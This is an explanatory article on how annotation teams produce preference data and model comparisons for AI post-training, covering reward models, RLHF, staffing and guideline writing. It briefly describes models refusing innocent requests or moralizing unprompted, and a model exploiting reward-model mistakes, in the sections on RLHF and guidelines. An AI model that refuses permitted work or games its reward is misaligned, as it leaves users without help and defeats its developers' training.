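# How in-house annotation teams produce preference data and model comparisons for AI alignment

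## What annotators make and how it is used in training

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. A model at that stage makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of the material for that stage has come from annotators, whom developers pay to write, edit, label or compare model outputs. Their work is one of the main ways a developer's idea of good behaviour gets into a model, so it is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

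*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public descriptions of the work. It explains how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The models are obsolete, but the basic steps are still the easiest introduction to the subject.

### One prompt, three uses

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on post-training, uses the example of a user who wants a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. An annotator might write the poem. The prompt and the poem together make a demonstration, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers.

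Once the model can write passable poems, the developer has it write two and asks an annotator which is better. Suppose one follows the rule about the letter g but reads awkwardly, and the other reads well but breaks the rule in its third sentence. The annotator has to decide how much the rule matters, ideally with help from the guidelines, which are the developer's written instructions for such cases. The annotator's choice between the poems is a preference label, and the prompt with its two answers is a comparison.

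Later, the developer has two versions of the model and wants to know which to release. Each is a checkpoint, a saved state of a model at some point in its training. The annotator sees one poem from each version, without knowing which version wrote which, and again picks the better one. Side-by-side comparisons over many prompts give a win rate, the share of comparisons that one version wins, with ties usually counting as half.

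Annotators see almost the same screen when they label a comparison for training as when they judge two versions before release. Developers use the preference labels to change the model and the side-by-side judgments to inform decisions about it. A careful developer would not really use the same goldfish prompt for all three uses, because a model might do well on a test prompt merely because it had trained on it. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that nobody whose requests went into training also supplied requests for the test.

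### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During fine-tuning, the training program runs the goldfish prompt and the annotator's poem through the model and looks up the probability of each token in the poem. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the annotator's tokens more likely, and does the same for thousands of other demonstrations. The loss usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, because the aim is to train the model to answer such requests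 rather than write them.

Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this step and went through the data sixteen times. The loss on demonstrations outside the training set stopped improving after the first pass, but the extra passes still raised people's ratings of the answers. Evidently, an answer can satisfy readers more without matching an annotator's exact words more closely, and supervised fine-tuning measures only the match. It also shows the model no bad answers, so the model gets no direct information about which faults readers mind most.

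### Learning from preference labels

Preference labels supply that information, usually through a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. To build theirs, OpenAI's team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a score.

Annotators never supply the scores themselves. They only say which of two answers is better, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such choices to scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

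P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. The training loss for one label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model scores the first goldfish poem at 1.5 and the second at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the first poem a 0.73 chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first poem, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second, which had only a 0.27 chance.

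Training then moves the scores toward the annotator's choice, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the reward model gave that choice. In the example, the strength is 0.27 when the annotator agrees with the reward model and 0.73 when the annotator disagrees. An unexpected label therefore moves the scores almost three times as strongly as an expected one, whether it corrects an error in the reward model or results from a misclick.

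Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. They also got more comparisons from each prompt by asking annotators to rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

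The same researchers also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of people whose labels they weren't trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of those in the group left out. Random guessing would get 50%. So most of what the models had learned carried over to other people, at least those OpenAI had picked with the same screening test.

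A more basic worry about the formula is that it gives every answer one fixed score. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that real preferences drift over time and shift with the framing of the question, and that a single number has to combine honesty, tone, length and much else. Preferences can also be circular. If annotators prefer poem A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, and training settles on a compromise. The method is still useful, but a high score is best read as a prediction of what certain annotators would pick under certain instructions.

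### From scores to a better model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point, which limits how much it can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

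Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. An answer's score measures how much more likely the answer is under the model being trained than under the starting model.

RLHF is attractive because a limited number of human judgments can have a large effect. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts, and the reinforcement learning step then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In side-by-side comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the unaligned model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about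 the same rate. This suggests that the first group was not just recognising its own taste.

### Why people compare answers, and what machines now check

According to Lambert, one of the core intuitions behind preference data is that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. For example, few people can write a good poem about a goldfish, but many more can tell which of two poems is better. The intuition probably holds better for poems than for long technical answers, where finding a flaw can take as much knowledge as writing a correct answer.

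Comparison also works when neither answer is good, because the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. A model can learn something from a well-labelled pair even if both answers are wrong. A preference label alone is therefore not evidence that the chosen answer is true.

The other reason to ask people is that many qualities can't be checked automatically, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. For the goldfish prompt, a few lines of code can verify that every sentence starts with g, but not that the poem is charming.

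Developers now use checks in training where they exist. In mathematics, they can compare the model's final answer with a known solution, and in programming, they can run the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checks can also produce preference pairs. A developer can ask a model for the goldfish poem once with the letter rule and once without it, then mark the poem that obeys the rule as better without paying an annotator.

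In AI feedback, a language model acts as a judge and provides some of the preference labels instead of a person. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use no human labels and rely on AI feedback or on reward models trained by others, because human data is expensive and difficult to collect. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI judges. Apart from preference labeling, people now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

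### Who the annotators are

An in-house team consists of annotators whom the developer employs or contracts directly and who can talk to its researchers and engineers without an intermediary. This direct contact matters when the guidelines don't cover a case, such as a goldfish poem that keeps to the letter g by lapsing into nonsense. An in-house annotator can ask the person who will train on the label, whereas vendor annotators, whom an outside company supplies and manages, generally have to ask through that company.

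*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) shows the two arrangements within one project on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers met their seven internal annotators, individually and as a group, as often as needed, but could not directly contact the 40 annotators from a professional annotation company.

Contractors can also have direct contact with researchers. OpenAI found its InstructGPT annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, but its own researchers chose them with a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These directly managed contractors were not employees, but in daily work they were much like an in-house team.

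Some teams combine in-house and outside annotators. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, about 40% of the annotators were researchers and trained specialists from the project, and an outside contractor supplied the rest. Prompts on toxic, controversial or adversarial topics went only to annotators from NASK, an affiliated institution, who had extra training in ethics and safety.

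The largest developers rarely disclose such detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had disclosed about their flagship models as of mid-2025. The companies averaged 31% on how they acquire training data, with Anthropic at 25%, OpenAI at 8% and xAI at 0%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all three questions relevant to annotators, which cover where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the developer gives, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

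Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the index, records that Anthropic has "internal data generation teams" and various outside vendors. Anthropic sets wellbeing standards for crowd-work vendors but treats further details of its sources as proprietary. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* has "Not disclosed" under each of the three questions. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Research* describes a Human Data team whose engineers work with researchers on systems for collecting feedback, labelling data and evaluating models. The advertisement is for an engineering role and barely mentions the annotators.

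Even a good score can be uninformative. IBM got full marks for data acquisition, but Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that the company earned the labour practices point by stating that nobody had created new data to train its model.

Academic papers supply only some of the missing information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much material was annotated, but they often left out training, pay, how disputed labels were handled and how closely annotators agreed. These omissions were especially common in studies that evaluate models.

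## Hiring the team and connecting it to the engineers

In-house annotators can ask researchers questions directly, but researchers who are training models have little time to brief and correct dozens of annotators, so developers employ other people to organise the work. Most of the public evidence about these people comes from job advertisements, which describe intended duties that may differ from the actual work.

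### Who does what

Annotators produce the data that researchers want for a purpose such as correcting a fault in a model. Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, contracts some of its annotators directly. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* (2026) describes an annotator who ranks answers and justifies each judgment in writing, writes prompts and answers, corrects model output, and tries to provoke unsafe or wrong answers. Cohere also wants annotators to report cases that the guidelines don't cover instead of guessing.

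An annotation lead runs the team from day to day. Cohere's *Annotation Operations Lead* advertises for someone to manage annotators who work on programming tasks. The lead meets briefly with them every day, reviews their data, trains newcomers and manages performance. Cohere asked for at least two years of hands-on coding experience, presumably because the lead has to understand the code to tell whether an annotator has judged it well. In Cohere's *Senior Annotation Operations Lead*, the lead also writes instructions and reviews data from outside vendors. For this role, Cohere looks for a background in teaching or an eagerness to teach.

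Program managers connect the people who need data with the people who make it. OpenAI divides this work between at least two jobs. The *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* works out with researchers what data they need and how to measure its quality, then tracks each campaign with dashboards. The *Program Manager, Human Data* works more closely with the annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers. This manager writes instructions, checks labelled data, gives feedback and calibrates the trainers so that they apply the same standard. Both managers also work with outside vendors, so the job advertisements do not show that all of OpenAI's trainers are in-house.

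A tooling engineer builds the interface annotators use and the systems that send their labels to training. OpenAI also makes this engineer responsible for security, since the same systems can give annotators access to unreleased models.

### From a research question to a finished batch

No developer has published a full record of a data request, but the advertised duties suggest how a request is probably handled. Suppose a researcher notices that a model asked to review a user's code praises it at length before mentioning a serious bug.

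The researcher and a program manager first have to turn this complaint into a task for annotators. They decide whether the fault is the praise or the late mention of the bug, and whether they need demonstrations of good reviews or preference labels on existing ones. They also decide how many items to collect, what result would count as success, and who can do the work, since an annotator who can't find the bug will probably choose the friendlier review.

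The program manager or the annotation lead then drafts instructions, and the engineer might add a box for marking the faulty line. A few annotators try a small batch. If they disagree about whether untidy variable names count as a bug, the researcher can settle the question that afternoon, and the answer can be added to the instructions before hundreds of labels depend on it.

During the full batch, the lead answers questions and reviews samples while the program manager watches speed and quality. The engineer delivers the labels, ideally with a record of who made each one and under which version of the guidelines. The researcher trains a model on them and tests it. The test might show, for example, that the model now starts every review by pointing out a bug, however trivial. The researcher then takes that finding to the program manager as a new request, and the annotators who made the first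 batch are well placed to explain what went wrong.

### How OpenAI screened and supervised its early contractors

In OpenAI's early projects, the researchers did much of this work themselves. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators on an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers thought fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. The new team set out to prevent the same mismatch.

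OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the annotators who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

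OpenAI paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. After training, annotators could ask questions and discuss difficult pairs in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional one-to-one video calls about disagreements. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a common pool, so the researchers could see whose judgments were diverging from the others'. They dismissed the weakest performers.

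It isn't clear how much the dismissals improved the model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from annotators with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve. But the worst candidates had already failed the training stage, so this result doesn't count against screening.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed people who could handle a much wider range of requests, including sensitive ones. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive passages, meaning those likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and rank several answers to the same prompt, then compared both sets of labels with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team whose members could together cover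 many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers treated these as soft limits and used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymised results. Supervision then followed the same pattern as in the summarisation project.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that when developers select annotators who agree with the researchers, the model learns the researchers' preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats InstructGPT as a clear case of "extension", in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to more examples than the designers could label themselves. Selecting for agreement is reasonable when a developer has a policy and wants people to apply it, but it is a poor way to find out what the public prefers, because candidates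 who consistently disagree with the researchers are the least likely to be hired.

Ouyang and colleagues also roughly tested whether screening helped. The second group of annotators came from the same vendors but took no screening test. They reached the same verdict on InstructGPT as the first group and agreed with one another at least as often as the first group did. However, the test was mainly meant to find people who could deal with sensitive material, and only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts were sensitive, so better judgment on those prompts would barely change an overall win rate.

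Other developers have used similar tests. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, Meta tested Llama 2 annotators on how well they understood its guidelines, read and wrote, and handled sensitive topics. Meta did not disclose how many people it hired, and the tests may have applied only to those who wrote demonstrations. The *PLLuM* project required everyone, including its own researchers, to complete a calibration phase and reach a set level of agreement with expert labels. In 2026, Cohere asked generalist applicants for writing samples, then gave them an annotation test and a short video interview.

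### What direct contact changed at IBM

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* is the most detailed comparison of direct and indirect contact. From May 2024 to May 2025, IBM researchers followed 7 internal and 40 external annotators who were writing conversations to test systems that look up documents before answering.

At each turn, the annotator asked a question, and the system found at least three passages and drafted an answer. The annotator marked which passages were relevant, searched for others, and corrected the draft. The researchers wanted conversations that would be hard for such a system, so they counted a conversation as better if it was longer, more of the system's answers needed correcting, and it drew on more distinct passages.

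Internal annotators could reach the researchers by instant message, email or video call. External annotators sent questions through a representative of their company, who met with the researchers weekly. The researchers answered in batches, and the representative decided how to pass the answers on.

In a small pilot, the two groups produced similar work, and both made their conversations too easy. The researchers then revised the instructions and added examples for both groups. They also met the internal annotators online and gave them feedback during another short pilot. In the main task, the two groups' results differed greatly.

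| Average per conversation | Internal, pilot | External, pilot | Internal, main task | External, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Edited answers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Unique relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

Internal annotators reported spending an average of 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, and external annotators 30 to 45. Reviewers could correct a conversation before accepting it, and they accepted 87% of the internal conversations and 69% of the external ones. The vendor had already removed the weakest external work, rejecting 309 of 800 conversations. If the external conversations that went to review were typical of all those the vendor kept, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks.

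The similar pilot results make it less likely that the internal group was better from the start. But the groups differed in more than their access to researchers. IBM paid internal annotators by the hour and external ones for each accepted conversation, so an external annotator earned nothing extra by continuing past the minimum length. Dividing the averages by the number of turns makes the gap much smaller. Internal annotators corrected 0.9 answers per turn and external annotators 0.7, and both groups spent roughly 7 to 11 minutes on a turn. Much of the difference is therefore due to internal annotators continuing for longer, which hourly pay would encourage.

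The internal annotators were also more experienced. Five of the seven had worked in annotation for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. Most reviewers were internal annotators, who may have preferred their own group's style. To check for bias, the researchers looked at automated warnings about faults such as too few edits. At least one warning appeared on 74% of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, but also on 60% of those they accepted, so the warnings are only weak evidence that the rejections were justified.

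The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of difficulty. Reviewers accepted 72% of a set of conversations written by a language model, a slightly higher rate than for the external group's conversations, even though the model's conversations drew on far fewer passages.

The IBM researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled study and that they were still learning about the task as it went on. The task also involved long pieces of writing rather than preference labels. Choosing between two answers is much quicker and leaves less room for misunderstanding the procedure, so direct contact might matter less for preference labels, except on cases the guidelines leave open.

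Perhaps the most useful finding for a manager is that the researchers used internal annotators' comments to improve the external group's guidelines and tutorial videos. The internal annotators had already raised many of the faults that appeared in the external group's conversations, while the external annotators sent no comments on the tutorials. An in-house team of seven that can easily report problems may therefore improve the work of forty external annotators who can't easily do so.

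### Choosing between in-house, vendor and mixed staffing

An in-house team is most useful while a task is still changing. When researchers revise the guidelines every few days, a misunderstanding that isn't corrected until a weekly meeting can spoil a week of labels. Once the guidelines have settled and annotators rarely have questions, a vendor's slower communication does less damage.

Confidentiality is another reason to work in-house, especially when annotators compare unreleased checkpoints or write prompts for a secret test, but the employment arrangement provides only part of the protection. Cohere's generalists are independent contractors who work remotely on their own laptops and may have other clients. Cohere requires them to keep its projects confidential and asks them to declare any work for a direct competitor. A developer with a serious secret would probably want stricter control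 of devices and access.

A vendor's main advantage is volume. IBM's external annotators produced about 5,000 conversations during the study and its internal annotators about 1,500, though the internal annotators produced more per person. The larger external group also brought more variety to the questions. According to *How Cohere Scaled Preference-Based Fine-Tuning for Enterprise LLMs*, the data company Appen supplied Cohere with 200 people for 12 weeks, and they worked a little over 2,400 hours in total, or about an hour a week each. That schedule would make little sense for an in-house team, but it brings in many different judgments. Appen published the account to advertise its services, so its figures are more useful than its praise.

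Developers can use either vendors or in-house annotators for language-specific work. A developer that needs a few hundred labels in each of thirty languages can hardly employ thirty small teams, and a vendor may already have the people. Steady work in one language is easier to bring in-house. Cohere, for example, has sought Japanese annotators in Canada on 12-month contracts for at least 16 hours a week.

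A developer can hire people with rare expertise only if it can find and attract them, and a general vendor may have no better access to them. The manager described in OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Human Data* recruits expert trainers through universities, targeted searches and referrals, then connects them to research projects. Direct contact between researchers and annotators matters more when the annotators are experts, because a researcher may not know enough about a field such as bond trading to write the guidelines without them.

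The costs of in-house teams and vendors are hard to compare. OpenAI advertised its program manager's job at $207,000 to $230,000 a year. Even the lower figure would cover a year's pay for at least eight of Cohere's generalists working 16 hours a week. An in-house team has to pay such managers, as well as engineers, even in months when the annotators have no work. Vendors spread those costs over many clients, but they charge for doing so, and the developer still has to check their work.

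Rejected work can also cancel out a low price. Very roughly, IBM's figures imply that external annotators spent 70 to 105 minutes for each conversation that would pass both checks. Internal annotators spent 70 to 85 minutes for each one, and their conversations were nearly twice as long. IBM did not pay the full cost of the rejected work, because external annotators received no extra pay for rejected conversations or for redoing them.

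The IBM researchers recommend combining internal and external teams. The internal team tries the task first and corrects the guidelines, the external team produces most of the material, and the internal team reviews and repairs it. External annotators can also take on smaller jobs, such as writing an opening question vague enough that the system ought to ask for clarification. However, internal annotators took 30 to 45 minutes to review a conversation, about as long as an external annotator took to write one, so this arrangement saves effort only if the first drafts are good enough to repair.

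### xAI's move from generalists to specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built an unusually large in-house team to train its chatbot, Grok. It had about 1,500 annotators, whom it called AI tutors, until it dismissed at least 500 of them on the evening of 12 September 2025. That left about 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider.

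The company had tested its tutors beforehand. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that the tests covered science, coding, finance, medicine, safety work, Grok's personality and a category called "shitposters and doomscrollers". More than 200 workers used a check-mark emoji to acknowledge the order to take the tests, and over 100 replied with questions and concerns.

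The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) quotes an email in which xAI told staff that it would prioritize specialist tutors and scale back general roles. The company also publicly promised to make the specialist team ten times larger. One plausible reason is that as a model improves, its remaining mistakes in medicine or finance become harder for a layperson to notice, and a generalist's preference labels increasingly reflect style. But many users ask for everyday advice or a joke, and specialists have no special authority in judging those responses.

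xAI continued to recruit experts in early 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes its search in March for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. The company also sought accountants, scientists and even comedians. By early June it had paused the hiring of specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The same report contrasts xAI's approach with that of its rivals, which typically rely heavily on contractors from outside firms.

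A few days later, xAI put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service, in charge of the human data team. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) puts the team's experts in the hundreds. That figure can't show whether the tenfold expansion happened without a count of the specialists xAI had in September 2025. Musk's AI work has since become part of SpaceX. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* describes later layoffs of around 60 people, but they worked on image and video generation.

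### Pay, job security and disturbing material

xAI's annotators had direct contracts with the developer, but this gave them little security. The company cut off their access to its systems as soon as it had notified them, although it promised to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Immediate removal protects company secrets. It also leaves no time for departing annotators to explain the unwritten rules they had worked out for difficult cases.

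Work can be uncertain even without layoffs. In July 2026, Cohere offered its generalists in Canada 30 Canadian dollars an hour, or 480 dollars for a 16-hour week. It warned them that continuous work was not guaranteed, and as contractors they receive no health benefits. When a contractor leaves for steadier work, the lead has to train a replacement.

Pay also affects how carefully people work, but developers have trouble rewarding care directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons. Annotators can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is often no correct label to check their work against. The quality of the finished model is also a late and noisy sign of one person's effort, because it depends on everyone's labels. Payment per item encourages speed, while hourly pay removes that pressure but doesn't reward extra care. In its summarisation project, OpenAI combined hourly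 pay with regular checks and feedback. This approach needs supervisors with time to read the work.

The InstructGPT contractors who answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues generally said they enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and valued the researchers' communication, though some found the work repetitive. Only 19 people replied, and dissatisfied contractors may have been less willing to answer a questionnaire from their client.

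Some of the work is unpleasant, because a model can't learn to handle abusive or explicit requests unless somebody writes and judges examples. Cohere warns applicants for its generalist job that they may see explicit and offensive text. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026) offers 45 Canadian dollars an hour, 50% more than the generalist rate, which may reflect scarcer skills, harder material or both. An annotator who is upset or numbed by a long run of such text is likely to judge it less consistently. A lead who speaks to the team every day is more likely to notice and can move the annotator to other work, provided the annotator doesn't lose paid hours.

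## Writing the guidelines and training annotators on them

Written guidelines let researchers answer a question about a hard case once for all annotators, including those who join months later, instead of answering each person separately. Guidelines are hard to write, partly because researchers often haven't decided exactly what they want until an annotator asks.

Suppose a user tells a model that they took ibuprofen two hours ago, still have a headache, and want to know whether they can take paracetamol too. The model gives a direct answer and a cautious one. The direct answer says that most healthy adults can take both, gives the daily limit for paracetamol, and warns people with liver disease to check first. The cautious answer says that mixing medicines can be risky and recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist. Neither is false. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes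 that people may prefer caution in safety-critical areas and dislike it in casual conversation, and this question has elements of both. Without further instructions, an annotator who has to pick the "better" answer must decide for themselves how cautious the model should be about medical questions.

### From a goal to a usable rule

The developer begins by stating what the model should do, for example that it should give people useful health information without endangering them. That goal contains at least three criteria (accuracy, usefulness and safety), and each needs a description that an annotator can check an answer against. "Useful" might mean that the user could act on the answer right away without looking anything else up.

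The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a good test of whether a rule is specific enough: one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. "Be honest" is too vague to pass. OpenAI also wants writers to point out and resolve conflicts between rules. For instance, its models should be warm and should not lie, so the company specifies that they should not tell white lies to be polite.

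OpenAI originally planned for researchers and annotators to use the Model Spec as guidelines when producing RLHF data, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. The Model Spec is a general reference, though, and annotators would still need instructions for each task.

Worked examples show where a rule stops applying. OpenAI's Model Spec uses relatively few, mostly hard prompts near a boundary, and usually pairs an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company; the acceptable answer provides it, while the unacceptable one first raises the ethics of starting such a company. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version of the spec, objects that many of the examples were too easy because every consideration pointed to the same answer. Annotation guidelines can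 have the same fault. If the only medical example involves someone who has swallowed a whole packet of pills, annotators don't learn how to judge answers to someone with a headache.

### How OpenAI ranked three criteria

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions that InstructGPT's contractors used in the final evaluation. They defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer addresses what the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. A truthful answer corrects false premises, so a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reply that she didn't, rather than that the matter is unclear. Harm included damage to people, property, the environment and important institutions, and one example was bad real-world advice.

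They then ranked the criteria. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness. Annotators were to prefer a more helpful but less truthful or harmless answer only if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task did not seem to be in a "high stakes domain", such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

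For borderline cases, annotators asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

When the same contractors labelled training data, they put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explained that a different order would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request, because applications carry different risks and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. The researchers left that problem for later and used the final evaluation to measure what they "really care about".

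For the headache question, an annotator labelling training data would probably have chosen the direct answer. In the final evaluation, the same annotator would have had to choose the cautious answer if the direct one seemed even slightly less safe, because medicine is a high-stakes domain. Both labels would have been correct, but they would contradict each other if the developer later pooled the data.

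The researchers also revised the instructions as they learned. At first, annotators judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required them to guess too much about how customers would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Revisions can leave errors in guidelines. In separate instructions on toxic text, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rate how plausibly an answer continued the prompt. The instructions first gave the scale as 0 to 2, then defined it as 1 to 7, and later used a score of 2 as an example of a plausible continuation, although a 2 on the seven-point scale is close to "not at all plausible". Someone probably changed the scale without updating the other passages.

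### Guidelines published since

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full annotation guidelines for a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected to train reward models. More than 6,400 annotators from two vendors supplied the labels, so the researchers couldn't rely on a shared chat room to answer questions the guidelines left open.

NVIDIA's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. Overall helpfulness largely determined the preference, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and complexity counted only when the answers tied on everything else. In a complete tie, annotators slightly preferred the shorter answer. They also weighed mistakes by their effect rather than their number. In one example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that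 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is preferred to one that names England but gets both details right.

The guidelines contain no rule for weighing safety against helpfulness, because NVIDIA kept cases where the two conflict out of the data. Annotators flagged and skipped any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the headache question would have received no label. This avoids contested judgments, but a reward model trained on the data learns nothing directly about how cautious a medical answer should be.

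Even these detailed rules left room for interpretation, since a one-point difference in helpfulness could justify either "slightly better" or "better". Annotators at the vendor that handled multilingual prompts gave mostly mild preferences, while the other vendor's annotators gave stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Because the categories overlapped, both groups could have been following the guidelines.

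Changing the instructions probably changes what annotators notice. For programming tasks, NVIDIA also asked annotators to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. Annotators mentioned length or detail in 38% of their written reasons on these tasks, compared with 31% on general prompts. The programming answers were also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) takes a much looser approach. It partly adapts OpenAI's instructions but defines "helpful" as whatever the annotator personally finds more useful. This is reasonable for someone who wants to learn annotators' tastes, but a developer with a policy on medical advice might get labels that have little to do with that policy.

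### One question under two versions

Once a draft exists, the project lead runs a pilot, measures how often annotators agree and revises the guidelines to remove ambiguities. Later recruits practise on gold items, whose labels the team has already settled. If a recruit does poorly, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends improving the guidelines rather than retraining the person. This makes sense because the next recruit may well misread the same sentence.

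Imagine that a team's first draft contains a rule similar to OpenAI's:

> **Version 1.0.** For medical questions, prefer the safer answer, even if the other is much more helpful.

Six annotators judge the two headache answers. Four choose the cautious answer and two the direct one. In the discussion, the four explain that they considered any recommendation about medicine a risk. The other two argue that a user with a bad headache may not wait for a pharmacist, and is safer knowing the dose limit. All six followed the rule, but they disagreed about what "safer" meant. After consulting a pharmacist, the lead rewrites it:

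> **Version 1.1.** When an adult asks about common non-prescription medicines, prefer an accurate answer that includes the dose limit and main exceptions over one that only refers the user to a professional. Prefer the referral if the user mentions a child, pregnancy, a long-term illness, another medicine or an alarming symptom and the direct answer ignores it.

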